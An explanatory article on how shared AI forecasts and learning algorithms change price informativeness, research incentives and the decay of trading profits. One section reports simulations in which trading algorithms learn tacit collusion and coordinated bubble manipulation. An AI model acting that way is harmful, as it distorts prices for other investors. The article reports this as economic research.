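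In the example, with A = 1, B is 1 when n is 1. Tripling the number of copiers raises B only to 1.5, so each responds half as strongly, and multiplying the original number by nine raises B to 1.8. Precision rises from 2.67 to 2.94 to 2.99. In this model, adding copiers always makes the price more informative as long as the number of independent traders stays the same, but the gain soon becomes tiny.

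This reassuring result depends on copiers knowing how many others have the same forecast and correcting for it. A professional fund might try to do this. Somebody who asks a chatbot which shares to buy doesn't know how many other people got the same answer, and probably doesn't think about it. If the copiers in the example ignored each other, each would give the forecast its full weight of 2. With n = 5, B would be 10 and precision would be 2.37, below the peak of 3. Precision would fall towards 2 as more copiers joined.

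That is still higher than the precision of 1 without any copiers. But if the AI's error variance were 2 instead of 0.5, a large enough crowd of careless copiers would lower precision towards 0.5, and the price would be less precise than without the AI.

### When the AI forecast gets cheaper

Wang also lets the size of each group vary, with traders choosing whether to pay for an independent signal, pay for the AI signal or remain uninformed. The outcome depends on whether any traders remain uninformed.

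As long as some traders are uninformed and others do their own research, the two groups must be equally well off, or people would switch. The benefit of research depends on how much a trader can already learn from the price, so the cost of research determines how precise the price ends up. If AI gets cheaper, some uninformed traders start copying its forecasts, which makes the price more precise and research less worthwhile. Some traders then stop doing research, until the price is only as precise as it was before.

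The example below applies Wang's equations to a case where the AI forecast and each independent signal are equally accurate, with an error variance of 0.5. Research costs 0.44 in the model's units, the value has a variance of 1 before trading, z is 1 and traders' risk aversion is 0.5. These numbers are again only illustrative.

| Cost of AI forecast | Do own research | Copy the AI | Uninformed | Precision of the price | Precision for someone who already has the AI forecast |
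|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 41% | 0% | 59% | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.09 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 77% | 0% | 2.67 | 0.86 |
| Free | 13% | 87% | 0% | 2.08 | 0.29 |

An ordinary observer would notice no change over the first three rows because the price stays equally informative, but the AI forecast makes up a growing share of that information. The last column gives the precision, A²/z, of what remains after subtracting the copiers' effect on the price. A lender who already uses the same AI model learns much less from the price in the second row than in the first, and almost nothing once AI is free. Shimao's distinction between new facts and better readings of old ones leads to a similar split between observers.

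Once the AI forecast costs less than about 0.05, no traders are left uninformed, so every new copier is someone who used to do their own research. The price then becomes less precise. This effect depends on the AI's accuracy. According to Wang, a cheaper AI forecast lowers precision when no one is uninformed and the AI is less accurate than independent signals. When the AI is far more accurate than those signals, extra copying raises precision.

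If the AI is only somewhat more accurate, extra copying makes the price more informative when very few people copy or when almost everybody does, and less informative in between. The first copiers replace their own weaker signal with the AI's stronger one, and there are too few of them for their shared error to matter. When almost everybody copies, the AI's error already dominates the price, and the few remaining researchers contribute little.

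A cheap AI forecast can also give the market multiple equilibria. Wang proves that when the AI is less accurate than independent signals, some combinations of costs are consistent with both a market where more people do research and one where fewer do. Researchers and copiers also learn from the price, but only copiers can subtract the AI's error from it, because they know the forecast. As copying spreads, the AI's error makes the price less informative for researchers but not for copiers, so copying becomes relatively more attractive.

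When researchers give up, though, the price contains less independent information for copiers to learn from, which makes copying less attractive. This effect is weak once few researchers are left, so copying can then lead to more copying. A market could move from one outcome to another without any change in the cost or accuracy of AI.

Wang's proof shows that such costs exist, but not how common they are. There is only one outcome if the AI is accurate enough, or if it is only as accurate as independent signals and traders know little about the asset beforehand. In simulations with equal accuracy, several outcomes appeared when traders' prior knowledge was about five times as precise as the AI signal. This could be more typical of a large, stable company with a long public record than of a young one.

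### Large traders who know the same thing

Wang's traders are each too small to move the price, but a hedge fund often has to worry that its own orders will raise the price it pays. The standard model of this problem is Albert Kyle's from 1985, which Vives (2009) explains in detail in *Information and Learning in Markets*. In the model, one trader, the insider, knows what an asset is worth and trades alongside noise traders. Dealers see only the total of all orders and set the price at their best estimate of the value. The insider buys a little at a time, and the price reaches the true value only at the end of trading.

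A single round of trading shows what changes when several large traders have the same information. Suppose an asset is worth G more than its current price, and each unit bought raises the price by c. If n traders each buy x units, each earns

x × (G − c × n × x)

Taking the others' orders as given, each trader does best by choosing x = G/(c(n + 1)). Together they close n/(n + 1) of the gap between price and value. One trader closes half of it, two close two thirds and nine close 90%, apart from the effect of random orders. Competition also reduces the traders' combined profit. For a given c, two competing traders together earn about 11% less than one trader would alone.

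Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, studied the same competition over many rounds. A lone insider can wait, because nobody else will take the profit. When several traders have identical information, each tries to trade before the others, and most of what they know reaches the price very quickly. As the time between rounds shrinks towards zero, the price reflects all of it immediately. Vives adds that risk aversion speeds this up, because cautious traders want to finish before the price can move against them.

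Funds with the same accurate forecast would compete to trade on it and push it into the price almost at once, so outsiders would benefit from it sooner. But the traders in Holden and Subrahmanyam's model know the asset's true value, while funds that share an AI forecast know only the forecast. If it is $2 too high, their competition makes the price $2 too high. Trading on the forecast faster does not raise the 1/v limit in Wang's model.

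### Large traders who know different things

Large traders with different information are slower to reveal it through their trades. Suppose Ruth and Omar manage big funds. Each has different news, so each can learn more from a price move than the dealers can. If Ruth places a big order, she reveals more to Omar than to the dealers. Both therefore trade cautiously and hope the other will go first.

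Vives describes simulations of this waiting game that the economists Foster and Viswanathan published in 1996. The less alike the traders' signals were, the less information reached the price. Dealers gradually learned the average of the signals. A trader whose signal was above that average then knew that the others' signals must be mostly below it, so traders who began by agreeing about the asset ended up on opposite sides.

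Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, solved a version of the model with continuous trading. They found that after some date, the price is less informative than it would be if a single trader held all the private information. So much private information remains hidden near the end of trading that the market becomes almost illiquid, with dealers moving the price sharply in response to even a small order. When the traders' signals are identical, the model has no equilibrium of the usual kind, which fits the idea that traders with the same signal race to trade on it and reveal it immediately.

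If funds replace their own analysis with similar AI models, they have less reason to wait, so what they know reaches the price sooner, but collectively they know less. Researchers have measured correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 between AI models' errors, which puts real funds somewhere between racing to trade and waiting, especially if they combine a common model with their own data. The theoretical models of trading assume that each trader knows how similar the others' information is, which is hard to judge when funds don't publish which AI they use.

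### Algorithms that learn to hold back

The traders race because each tries to make as much as possible while there is still a gap to close. By the arithmetic above, two traders could earn more if each bought half of what a single insider would buy. They would split the insider's larger profit, and the price would close only half the gap instead of two thirds. People usually need an agreement to keep this up, because each is tempted to buy more while the other holds back.

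Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading algorithms can collude without an agreement. In their simulated market, several algorithms traded as speculators, and all of them were given the asset's true value. The other participants were noise traders and a group that ignored news and bought more when the price was low. The algorithms learned by trial and error which actions were profitable, a method called reinforcement learning.

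Each algorithm kept a table of the profit it expected from every action in every situation and updated it after each trade. It tried actions at random at first, then relied more and more on those that had earned the most. It could take account of only the previous period's price and asset value, and it could not communicate with the others. The algorithms learned to trade too little on what they knew, and they earned more than they would have if they had competed. This made the price less informative, even though every speculator knew the asset's value.

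Dou and colleagues identified two ways this happens. When there is little random trading, the algorithms learn to trade lightly under a threat of retaliation. If the price strays too far from its expected level, which may mean that one of them has bought more than its share, they all trade aggressively and everyone's profit falls. This requires prices informative enough to reveal a cheater. It also requires informed orders to have only a modest effect on the price, or there would be little profit to protect. They prove that these two conditions cannot both hold when random trading is heavy or when the market is already efficient.

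Dou and colleagues point out that the algorithms can police each other only if the price contains a lot of information, but doing so removes some of that information. Prices can therefore never be fully informative in a market where this behaviour is common.

When random trading is heavy, the algorithms can't learn the threat, but they still trade too little because their learning corrects overestimates of a trade's profit more reliably than underestimates. Suppose an algorithm buys aggressively on good news just as a wave of random buying pushes up the price, and it loses money. It lowers its estimate for aggressive buying and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. If random selling instead makes the same trade unusually profitable, the algorithm repeats it until the estimate falls to a realistic level.

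In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, an account of the research for the European Central Bank, Goldstein (2026) calls the learned threat "artificial intelligence" and the timidity "artificial stupidity". Profits were above the competitive level when random trading was light and when it was heavy, but not in between.

The journalist Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025): "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" Whether the behaviour counts as collusion matters for the law, but the price is equally uninformative either way.

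The design of the algorithms matters more, because timid trading raises profits only if the competing algorithms are equally naive. A better-designed rival could trade on the same information and take the profit, so timid trading is a risk mainly where many firms use similar software. The threat works best when there are few speculators and they care about future profits, and it weakens as more join.

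In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) trained algorithms to trade ten American stocks using public data, in a market whose other investors they modelled on real ones. They deliberately prevented the algorithms from basing decisions on past trades, so the algorithms could not learn to threaten each other with punishment.

The algorithms made prices more efficient and trading easier, but less so than perfectly rational traders would have. They fell short because each algorithm's trial trades added noise to the price the others were learning from. As more algorithms joined, they took positions that were too large, whereas Dou and colleagues' algorithms traded too little. Whether learning algorithms trade too much or too little seems to depend on what they can remember and how they learn. Neither experiment used LLMs.

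### Algorithms that plan ahead

The algorithms in the first set of experiments reacted to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) examines algorithms that could also anticipate how their trades would affect the market later. The simulated market contained feedback traders, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means to do so.

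When good news arrived, the informed algorithms all bought heavily and pushed the price above the asset's true value. The feedback traders then bought too, and the algorithms sold to them as the price fell. The algorithms did the reverse with bad news.

A bubble is harder to coordinate than trading less. Once the price is far above the value, each algorithm would do better by selling before the others. If one fails to join in at the start, no bubble forms, and the others have little way to punish it. The algorithms overcame both problems with a more elaborate version of the price threat, again without communicating.

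This kind of manipulation makes the price move too far in response to news, whereas in the holding-back experiments it moved too little. An observer who knew about the scheme could still learn something from a jump in the price, but one who took the jump at face value would overestimate the news.

The result requires strong feedback trading, only a few informed speculators, and arbitrageurs too constrained to stop them. If arbitrageurs could sell as much as they liked, they would profit from any bubble and shrink it. The algorithms also learned over many repetitions in a market with fixed rules, while a real market changes as its traders change.

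Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over well to real markets because AI agents, unlike human volunteers, don't know they are in a laboratory. But the simulated market must also resemble the real one, and checking that would require data on which traders use which algorithms. Goldstein notes that researchers don't have this data.

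## Why cheap AI forecasts can discourage independent research

The simulated algorithms that learned to hold back started with the asset's true value. In a real market, somebody has to spend money to find it out. Ruth has to spend a day at the supplier's and Omar has to phone shop managers, while anyone can get an AI forecast for next to nothing. Ruth will keep making the trip only if she can earn enough from it, and a cheap forecast can reduce what she earns.

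### Why some mispricing has to remain

Suppose the garden-tool maker's price jumped from $100 to $106 the moment Ruth learned about the orders. She could never buy below $106, so the trip would only cost her money, and next time she would stay at home. If everybody stayed at home, the price would reflect none of this news, and a single person who made the trip could make a large profit. Grossman and Stiglitz proved in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that such a market can never settle.

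Real markets keep working because noise hides Ruth's orders and lets her buy some shares before the price catches up. The market then settles with prices that are partly wrong, which Grossman and Stiglitz call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

How wrong they must be depends on the cost of research. In the model, the most a trader would pay for research is

value of research = 1/(2a) × ln(variance without research / variance with research)

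Here a is the trader's risk aversion, and the variances measure how uncertain the trader is about the asset's payoff after seeing the price. As in Wang's version of the model, people switch until the value of research equals its cost.

With a = 1 and a research cost of 0.1 in the model's units, the variance for people who rely on the price must be 1.22 times the variance for researchers. If research would halve the variance for somebody who couldn't see the price, then 22% of what the researchers know stays out of the price. At a research cost of 0.2, 49% stays out.

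Cheaper information therefore makes prices more informative in this model, but its traders can buy only one kind of information, at one cost. An AI forecast makes analyzing public documents cheap but leaves a supplier visit as expensive as before.

### Forecasts that replace research and forecasts that help it

Suppose that the garden-tool maker's payout depends on its sales and on a court case, each with a variance of 1, and that a is 1. Visiting the supplier gives Ruth an estimate of sales with an error variance of 1, which halves her variance for sales. Her total variance falls from 2 to 1.5, so the visit is worth 0.144 by the formula.

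Now an AI forecast based on public reports cuts the uncertainty about sales to 0.25 before she sets out. Her visit can lower it only to 0.2, which reduces total uncertainty from 1.25 to 1.2. The visit is therefore worth 0.020, 86% less than before. If the trip costs 0.1, she would make it without the forecast but not with it.

But suppose the AI predicts court cases well and is useless on sales. It cuts the variance of the court case to 0.25, and the visit then cuts the total variance from 1.25 to 0.75. The visit is now worth 0.255, or 78% more than without AI, because Ruth can bet more on her news about sales when the court case adds less risk. A cheap forecast discourages research into questions it already answers well and encourages research into the rest.

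AI can also make research take less work. In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) used detection software to identify AI-written posts about American shares between 2022 and 2024. On Seeking Alpha, a site that edits and pays for investment articles, authors were 22% more likely to use AI for a company they hadn't covered in six months. They also used it more for companies that few analysts followed.

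When AI-written articles there were strongly positive, the company's shares returned about 0.35% over the following week, while the tone of other articles did not predict returns. Private investors' trades in those shares also became better predictors of returns. On WallStreetBets, a loosely moderated Reddit forum, AI use followed surges of buying and was not associated with a similar improvement. These are associations, so AI may not have caused the differences, but they suggest that AI can extend research to neglected companies when somebody checks the result.

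### Why investors end up buying the same information

Information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. If satellite images of shops cost $1 million a month to collect and analyse, 100 subscribers would each have to pay $10,000 to cover the cost, while 100,000 subscribers would each pay only $10. The economist Laura Veldkamp's 2006 paper *Information Markets and the Comovement of Asset Prices* builds a model on this fact. In the model, competing sellers charge less for information that many people want, so investors have a reason to buy the same information as others.

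Investors also have a reason to seek information that others lack. *Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2019) explains that people who know the same things want the same assets, which makes those assets expensive and the knowledge less valuable. In the 2006 model, popular information can be cheap enough that investors buy it anyway. They then value many assets using the same few pieces of information, so news about one asset also moves the prices of others.

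AI forecasts fit this description unusually well because training a model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs very little. Users who have no interest in shares also help to pay for the training, so each investor pays even less than if investors alone shared the cost. Research on a small garden-tool maker has no such large group of users to share its cost.

*A Monopolistic Market for Information*, a 1986 paper by Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer, analyses a seller with no competitors. When buyers trade on the information, some of it moves into the price, where others can read it for free, and this lowers what every buyer will pay. The seller may therefore earn more by adding noise to the information. It earns even more by giving each customer a slightly different version, because the differences cancel out across many customers and don't disturb the price.

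A company that sells trading signals has the same reason to limit its customers or vary what they receive. A chatbot company has much less reason to do so, since most subscribers pay for other things and will stay even if its stock picks stop making money. If it did restrict its forecasts, a rival could offer similar ones.

Chatbots' answers already vary at random, and in the experiments by Begin and colleagues, more randomness made the answers from copies of a model differ more. A seller could use this randomness to give every customer a different forecast. The added noise would cancel out in the price, as Admati and Pfleiderer predict, but the model's own error would remain because every version contains it.

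### How private news loses its influence on prices

Research can also matter less without anybody giving it up. In the market that Shimao models, every investor receives a private clue for free, and the AI changes only how strongly they trade on it. The number of shares an investor buys for each unit of good news is

response = weight of the clue in the forecast / (risk aversion × remaining variance)

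In Ruth's case, the AI's sales forecast cuts the weight she gives her visit from 1/2 to 1/5. It also cuts the remaining variance from 1.5 to 1.2, which makes her trade more boldly. The first effect is larger, so her response falls from 0.33 shares to 0.17. If every investor's response halved in this way, the precision of the private information in the price would fall to a quarter of its previous level, because it is proportional to the square of their combined response.

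Shimao proves that this happens whenever a better forecast enters a market, provided two conditions hold. The private clues must concern whatever drives the payoff, and some risk must remain that neither the clues nor the AI can reduce, like the court case here. Without that risk, the two effects cancel exactly.

The proof also assumes that the AI reports the same degree of uncertainty in every situation. Shimao gives a counterexample in which an AI becomes more confident in ordinary times and less confident in unusual ones. Its forecasts improve, and so does the average precision of private information in the price. The proof covers only the first round of trading, before anyone adapts to the new prices.

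Shimao calculated the outcome in a market with two groups. One group, with 55% of investors, upgrades to an AI that can read three earlier periods of public data as well as the current one. The other keeps its old tools but has much more accurate private information. "Retraining" means that a group refits its forecasts to the prices it now sees.

| Stage | Precision of private information in the price |
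|---|---|
| Before anyone upgrades | 2.47 |
| First trading after the upgrade | 2.26 |
| Only the upgraded group retrains | 2.27 |
| Only the other group retrains | 1.99 |
| Both groups retrain | 2.07 |

Much of the damage after the first day came from investors who never bought the stronger AI. A simpler version of the market, which Shimao solves exactly, shows why this can happen. The upgraded traders' analysis makes the price a better guide, so other investors learn to rely on it and trade less on their own news. In the calculated market, these other investors had the best news to contribute.

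The total fall in precision is about 16%. An observer with the advanced AI loses only the 13% given earlier, because what someone learns from a price also depends on how much they already knew. An observer limited to current data learned 36% more from the price, so the gap between what the two learn, which measures the shared analysis, rose by more than 80%.

In this market, the limited observer's remaining uncertainty, measured by variance, fell from 0.207 to 0.160, while the advanced observer's rose only from 0.122 to 0.128. The limited observer therefore gained much more than the advanced observer lost. But this comparison leaves out research costs. If the clues cost money, some investors would probably stop buying them, and the advanced observer's loss would grow.

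The same free-riding affects spending on AI. In the calculated market, the benefit of upgrading to a better AI fell by 56% once the whole first group had upgraded, because the price already contained much of the information the better AI would have found. Shimao also trained neural networks to trade in a simulated market, where the benefit fell by 44%. That result comes from three training runs, and the networks' trading rules were still changing as they continued to learn from fresh data.

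The pattern held across many choices of numbers. Shimao tried 180 versions of the calculated market, and 147 reached a stable outcome. In all 147, the price became more useful to limited observers and less useful to advanced ones, and upgrading became less valuable. A separate proof shows that the three effects can occur together, but only while few investors have upgraded.

### Tests on earnings and on language models

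The evidence from real data is more indirect. Shimao followed up the earnings test, in which current market data helped a simple forecast about four times as much as a richer one, by measuring how share prices moved when companies announced their earnings. The part of an earnings surprise that only the richer model had predicted moved the price about a quarter as much, per unit, as the part that model had missed. Investors may already have traded on the predictable part, but it may also have mattered less to the company's value.

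Shimao also gave two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, anonymized financial accounts and past returns for 50 company-quarters, along with an invented research note predicting the next earnings surprise. When the note's prediction changed by one unit, GPT-5.2 moved its forecast by 0.75 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.71. Without the past returns, the figures were 0.71 and 0.68, so the gap between the models was 0.03 rather than 0.04.

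This only loosely fits the theory that a better reader of public data relies less on private news. Both models relied more on the note when they had more public data, whereas the theory predicts that better use of public data makes them rely on the note less. In a separate test on 20 companies, most of the gap remained when Shimao replaced a company's own returns with another company's. The newer model may simply treat long tables of numbers differently.

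None of these data show what happens when more investors adopt AI, so the claim that adoption removes private news from prices rests on the proofs and simulations.

### What earlier technology did to research

In *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (2018), Brian Weller compared how far share prices moved in the month before an earnings announcement with how far they moved when it came. If investors had done their research, much of the movement should have come early. In 54,879 stock-quarters, the amount of information in prices before the announcement was 9% to 13% lower for each standard deviation of extra algorithmic trading.

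Weller attributes the effect to algorithms that detect informed traders' orders and trade on them, which leaves less profit for the people who did the research. Those algorithms use order data, whereas language models use documents, so the size of the effect may differ. But the finding shows that a technology can speed up the use of existing information while discouraging people from finding more.

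Jérôme Dugast and Thierry Foucault found a related problem in *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness*, also from 2018. Rough signals are available early, while precise ones take time to produce. When rough signals get cheaper, more people trade on them and the price moves before the precise analysis is ready, which leaves less profit to be made from that analysis. The price can then end up less informative than when rough signals were expensive. An instant AI summary of an earnings report resembles a rough signal, and three weeks of an analyst's work resembles a precise one.

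*Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (2025), by the same two economists, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its model, quantitative funds search through data for good predictors. More data can lead them to stop searching sooner, but it always makes prices more informative. The results differ because abundant data improves the best available signal in this model, while in the earlier one it made poor signals cheaper.

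Farboodi and Veldkamp also find that prices can become more informative while research declines. In their model, investors choose between studying companies and studying other people's orders. As data processing improves, investors shift towards orders. Studying orders lets them identify trades that contain no information, bet against them and remove their effect from the price. They then learn more from the price about what researchers know, and trading on that knowledge makes the price more informative.

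This model may be too optimistic for shared AI forecasts, because order data helps traders remove other people's errors from the price, whereas traders who copy an AI forecast add its error. In the model, prices can also become more informative while people discover less about companies, so we can't judge the health of research from price informativeness alone.

### When the AI's mistakes pay for research

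If copying makes prices wrong, correcting them should be profitable. When Omar stopped talking to shop managers, the garden-tool maker's shares stayed at $110 instead of falling to $108, so the next person to phone the managers could earn $2 a share by selling. If the AI also overvalued the company by $5, that person could earn $7. These errors are also easy to look for, because anyone can ask the AI for its forecast and focus on what it left out.

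Grossman and Stiglitz make a strong version of this argument. In their model, noise affects the value of research only by making the price less informative. When noise rises, research becomes more profitable and more people do it, until the price is exactly as informative as before. To an outsider, an AI's errors look much like noise. Wang's model gives a similar result as long as some traders remain uninformed, although an increasing share of the price's information then comes from the AI.

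Traders stop correcting errors, however, when the profit no longer covers the cost of finding them. If the phone calls needed to find an error cost $20,000 and the caller can sell 5,000 shares, an error below $4 a share is not worth correcting. A large fund can spread the cost over millions of shares in a big company, so errors will probably remain larger in the share prices of small companies.

The researcher also needs the market to correct its error before they have to sell. If the error is about next quarter's earnings, the company's report will correct it, but no upcoming announcement will settle what a factory will earn in ten years. Until those earnings are known, the researcher can profit only if later buyers come to agree with them. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, investors sell to a later generation at a price that depends on what that generation knows. If those buyers follow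 the same AI forecast that the researcher disagrees with, the researcher may be right about the factory and still lose money.

These models also assume that anyone can become a researcher immediately by paying the cost. Omar took years to build his contacts among shop managers, and a fund that dismisses its analysts can't replace their experience the week an AI error appears. Nobody seems to have measured how long rebuilding that expertise would take, but if it takes years, prices could stay wrong for that long even when everybody can see a profit in correcting them.

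Researchers may find it harder to get started if the public record gets worse. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, news producers earn money when readers visit them, and lose it when readers get the same information from a platform or an AI. When all news is true, the amount of new information is

new information = ((1 − λ) × v / c)^(1/(ε − σ))

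where 1 − λ is the share of reading time that people spend with the producers themselves, v is the value readers place on news and c is the cost of producing it. The exponent depends on how fast costs rise with output (ε) and how quickly readers tire of extra news (σ). With ε = 2 and σ = 0.5, halving the time spent with producers cuts new information by 37%. Preventing the fall would require AI to double v/c, by making news more useful or cheaper to produce. In a discussion of the paper by Wei Li (2025), this balance between better transmission and weaker production is the central trade-off.

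Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet also consider false news, which is cheaper to produce and fools some readers. Without regulation, its share can rise as the amount of true news falls. An AI that learns from this mix would make larger mistakes. That would raise the reward for research, but researchers would also have to pay for facts that newspapers used to supply. Stiglitz argued in an interview with Gioino (2026), *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI’s hunger for internet comments could degrade*, that news producers have less reason to do original research when nobody makes AI companies pay for what they take. Some do pay, including OpenAI, which has a deal with News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal.

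## How profits shrink once a prediction is widely known

A trader who finds something the market has missed can profit from it only until enough other people find it too. Economists call this decline in profit "return decay" and have measured it mostly in strategies published in academic journals. The same process applies when people get a strategy from a chatbot.

Suppose shares tend to rise by 1% more than others in the month after a company's boss buys some. One such share costs $100 and will be worth $101 in a month. A fund that spots the pattern buys a few and earns about $1 on each. When other funds copy it, their buying lifts the price to $100.70 on the day the news comes out, and anyone who buys after that earns only 30 cents. If that only just covers their trading costs and the risk, funds stop buying there. Someone who wants to earn more has to buy earlier, perhaps by guessing which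 bosses are about to buy, and this moves part of the rise ahead of the news. The price still reaches $101, but most of the rise now happens by the end of the day the news comes out.

The half-life of a trading signal is the time it takes to lose half its initial profit. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that this half-life shortens as more traders use AI. Each new AI trader speeds up the decay more than the one before, because fewer other traders are left to absorb the AI traders' similar orders.

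Past returns can mislead researchers when they cover the period in which a prediction was becoming widely known. As more traders copy the prediction, they push the price up, and people who already hold the share earn an extra gain. *Understanding Alpha Decay* warns that researchers may take this gain as a sign that the pattern will last, when it comes from the pattern disappearing. For the most studied patterns in share returns, the measured profit differed from the true profit by about 1.4% a year.

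### What happened to 97 published predictors

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 predictors from 80 studies. Each predictor was a characteristic, such as a company's debt or its recent share returns, that helped to forecast which shares would do better than others. For each one, they simulated a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best outlook and sold short the fifth with the worst. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.

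| Period | Average length | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|
| The data in the original study | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After those data ended, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication, up to 2013 | 156 months | 0.264% |

Compared with its own returns in the original study, a predictor's return was on average 26% lower between the end of the study's data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. (The averages in the table imply 31% and 55% because they count every predictor equally, however many months of data it has.) A predictor that earned 1.00% a month in the original study would therefore earn about 0.74% a month before publication and 0.42% after it.

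Researchers try many ideas and publish the ones that worked, some of them only by chance. Chance patterns don't continue, so these predictors earn less in new data even if nobody trades on them. Luck probably causes most of the 26% fall in returns before publication, because few investors know about a predictor at that stage. But some investors read early drafts and trade on them, so luck explains at most 26 points of the total decay. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 points to investors who learned from the publication.

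McLean and Pontiff's trading data support this. After publication, trading volume in the shares rose by about 19%, and the gap in short selling between the supposedly overpriced shares and the underpriced ones roughly tripled. Returns stayed higher for predictors that relied on shares that are risky or expensive to trade. Trading became cheaper everywhere over those decades, which could have eroded profits even if nothing had been published, but returns still fell by 53% when McLean and Pontiff compared predictors within the same month.

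The decay was also slow and incomplete. Returns hardly changed in the first two years after publication and fell further in the third and fourth. A published predictor's returns also began to move with those of other published predictors, which suggests that the same investors had started trading on all of them. That would be dangerous if those investors had to sell at once.

### How much of the fall was luck

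Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, studied 241 return predictors in 39 countries, using data from 1980 to 2015. In the United States, returns from trading on these predictors fell by 38% after the original studies' data ended and by 62% after publication. None of the other 38 markets showed a reliable fall after publication.

Jacobs and Müller found signs that profits shrank after publication abroad only in some tests that focused on large companies or on the most profitable predictors. Investors abroad could read the same journals, so publication alone doesn't remove a pattern. Some investors must also be able to trade on it cheaply, and Jacobs and Müller think that barriers to trading kept such investors out of many foreign markets.

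The foreign results also help test whether the original returns were due to luck, because most of the predictors were found in American data. A pattern that appeared there by chance should not turn up in Japan or Germany. In major foreign markets, returns after the original studies' data ended were about two thirds as large as the original American returns. Luck could therefore explain at most about a third of the original returns, and Jacobs and Müller think it explains much less.

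Other researchers disagree about how much of the fall in returns comes from luck. Jacobs and Müller cite work by Chen and Zimmermann, who estimated in 2018 that correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print lucky results, lowers the original returns by only 12%. They also cite Linnainmaa and Roberts, who studied 36 predictors based on company accounts and found that returns were about 60% lower both before and after the period the original data covered. Investors could not have traded on a study before it was written, so luck seems to explain the lower returns in the earlier period. McLean and Pontiff measured a 58% fall, which leaves 46 points for trading if luck accounts for 12, but nothing if luck accounts for 60.

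In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) measured decay using the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return divided by how much its returns vary. Across the published strategies they tested, the ratio fell by 43% after publication. Publication year explained 30% of the differences in decay between strategies, and the fall grew by 5 percentage points for each later year. This fits both explanations, since later researchers had tried more ideas and later traders may have copied new ones faster.

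Signs that a strategy owed its success to accidents in the data, namely complicated rules and results that depended on a few shares or observations, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily investors could trade on the strategy added almost nothing. If trading caused most of the decay, those measures should have explained more, though they may be poor measures.

Trading very probably causes some of the decline in profits, because luck can't explain the rise in short selling. But any decline that comes from luck isn't evidence about prices, because there was never a real pattern for traders to remove.

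### GPT-4 and the news

The most detailed evidence for language models comes from *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023, updated 2025). They gave GPT-4 headlines from October 2021 to May 2024 about 4,123 American companies and asked whether each was good or bad for the share price in the short term. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have memorized the price changes that followed.

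GPT-4 answered yes, no or unknown, scored as 1, −1 and 0. When the insurer Cigna dropped its pursuit of a rival, Humana, a commercial news-scoring tool rated the news positive for Humana. GPT-4 rated it negative because Humana's shareholders would lose the premium a buyer would pay.

For news that came out overnight, Lopez-Lira and Tang simulated buying shares at the next market opening if GPT-4 scored the news as good, selling them short if it scored the news as bad, and closing the positions at the end of that day. Most of the price change had already happened by the opening. Between the previous close and the opening, prices moved in the direction of GPT-4's scores on 93% of days, by an average of 3.06% for the combined portfolio. They moved another 0.34% during the day and 0.19% on the next day.

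Drift, the price movement that comes after news is published, is the only part of the price change that a reader of the news could have earned. It was larger for small companies and after bad news. Prices adjusted at once to earnings reports but more slowly to news such as share dealing by company insiders. Before trading costs, the strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.97. A cost of 0.10% for each purchase and sale cut the ratio to 1.29, and a cost of 0.20% eliminated the profit.

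The annual Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang say this decline is consistent with the spread of language models, but that changing market conditions may also have contributed.

The timing is a problem for that explanation. The largest fall came before GPT-4's release in March 2023, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022. The figures are also noisy. A Sharpe ratio estimated from daily returns has a standard error of about 2 over one quarter and about 1.5 over five months, so the decline over the whole period is probably real, but no single step in it is certain. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) reports a similar pattern with TimesFM, Google's model for forecasting series of numbers. The Sharpe ratios of strategies built on such models declined steadily from early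 2023 to early 2025, with no sudden change when Google released either version of TimesFM.

### Why the profit disappears in their model

Lopez-Lira and Tang explain the drift with a model in which everybody sees the same news but some traders take longer to understand it. Suppose the news is worth $10 a share. Half the market works this out at once, and the other half at first values it at only $4. If both halves influence the price equally, it rises by $7 at first, then drifts up by the remaining $3 as the slow half catches up.

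If half of the slow traders ask a language model that reads the news as well as the fast traders do, the price rises by $8.50 at once and drifts up another $1.50 later. If all the slow traders ask it, the price rises by the full $10 at once, and nobody can profit by following the model. A weak language model can't earn anything even before others use it, because the price already reflects a better reading of the news than its own. GPT-1 and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, lost money trading on the drift.

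Lopez-Lira and Tang prove that, in their model, prices are closer to the asset's value when drift shrinks because slow traders have become better at interpreting news. But they assume that news arrives from outside for free, so no trader has to do research, such as visiting a supplier, to find it. The model therefore can't show whether cheap forecasts reduce research, and its conclusion about prices holds only for news that would have come out anyway.

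### Tests on 2025 and 2026 prices

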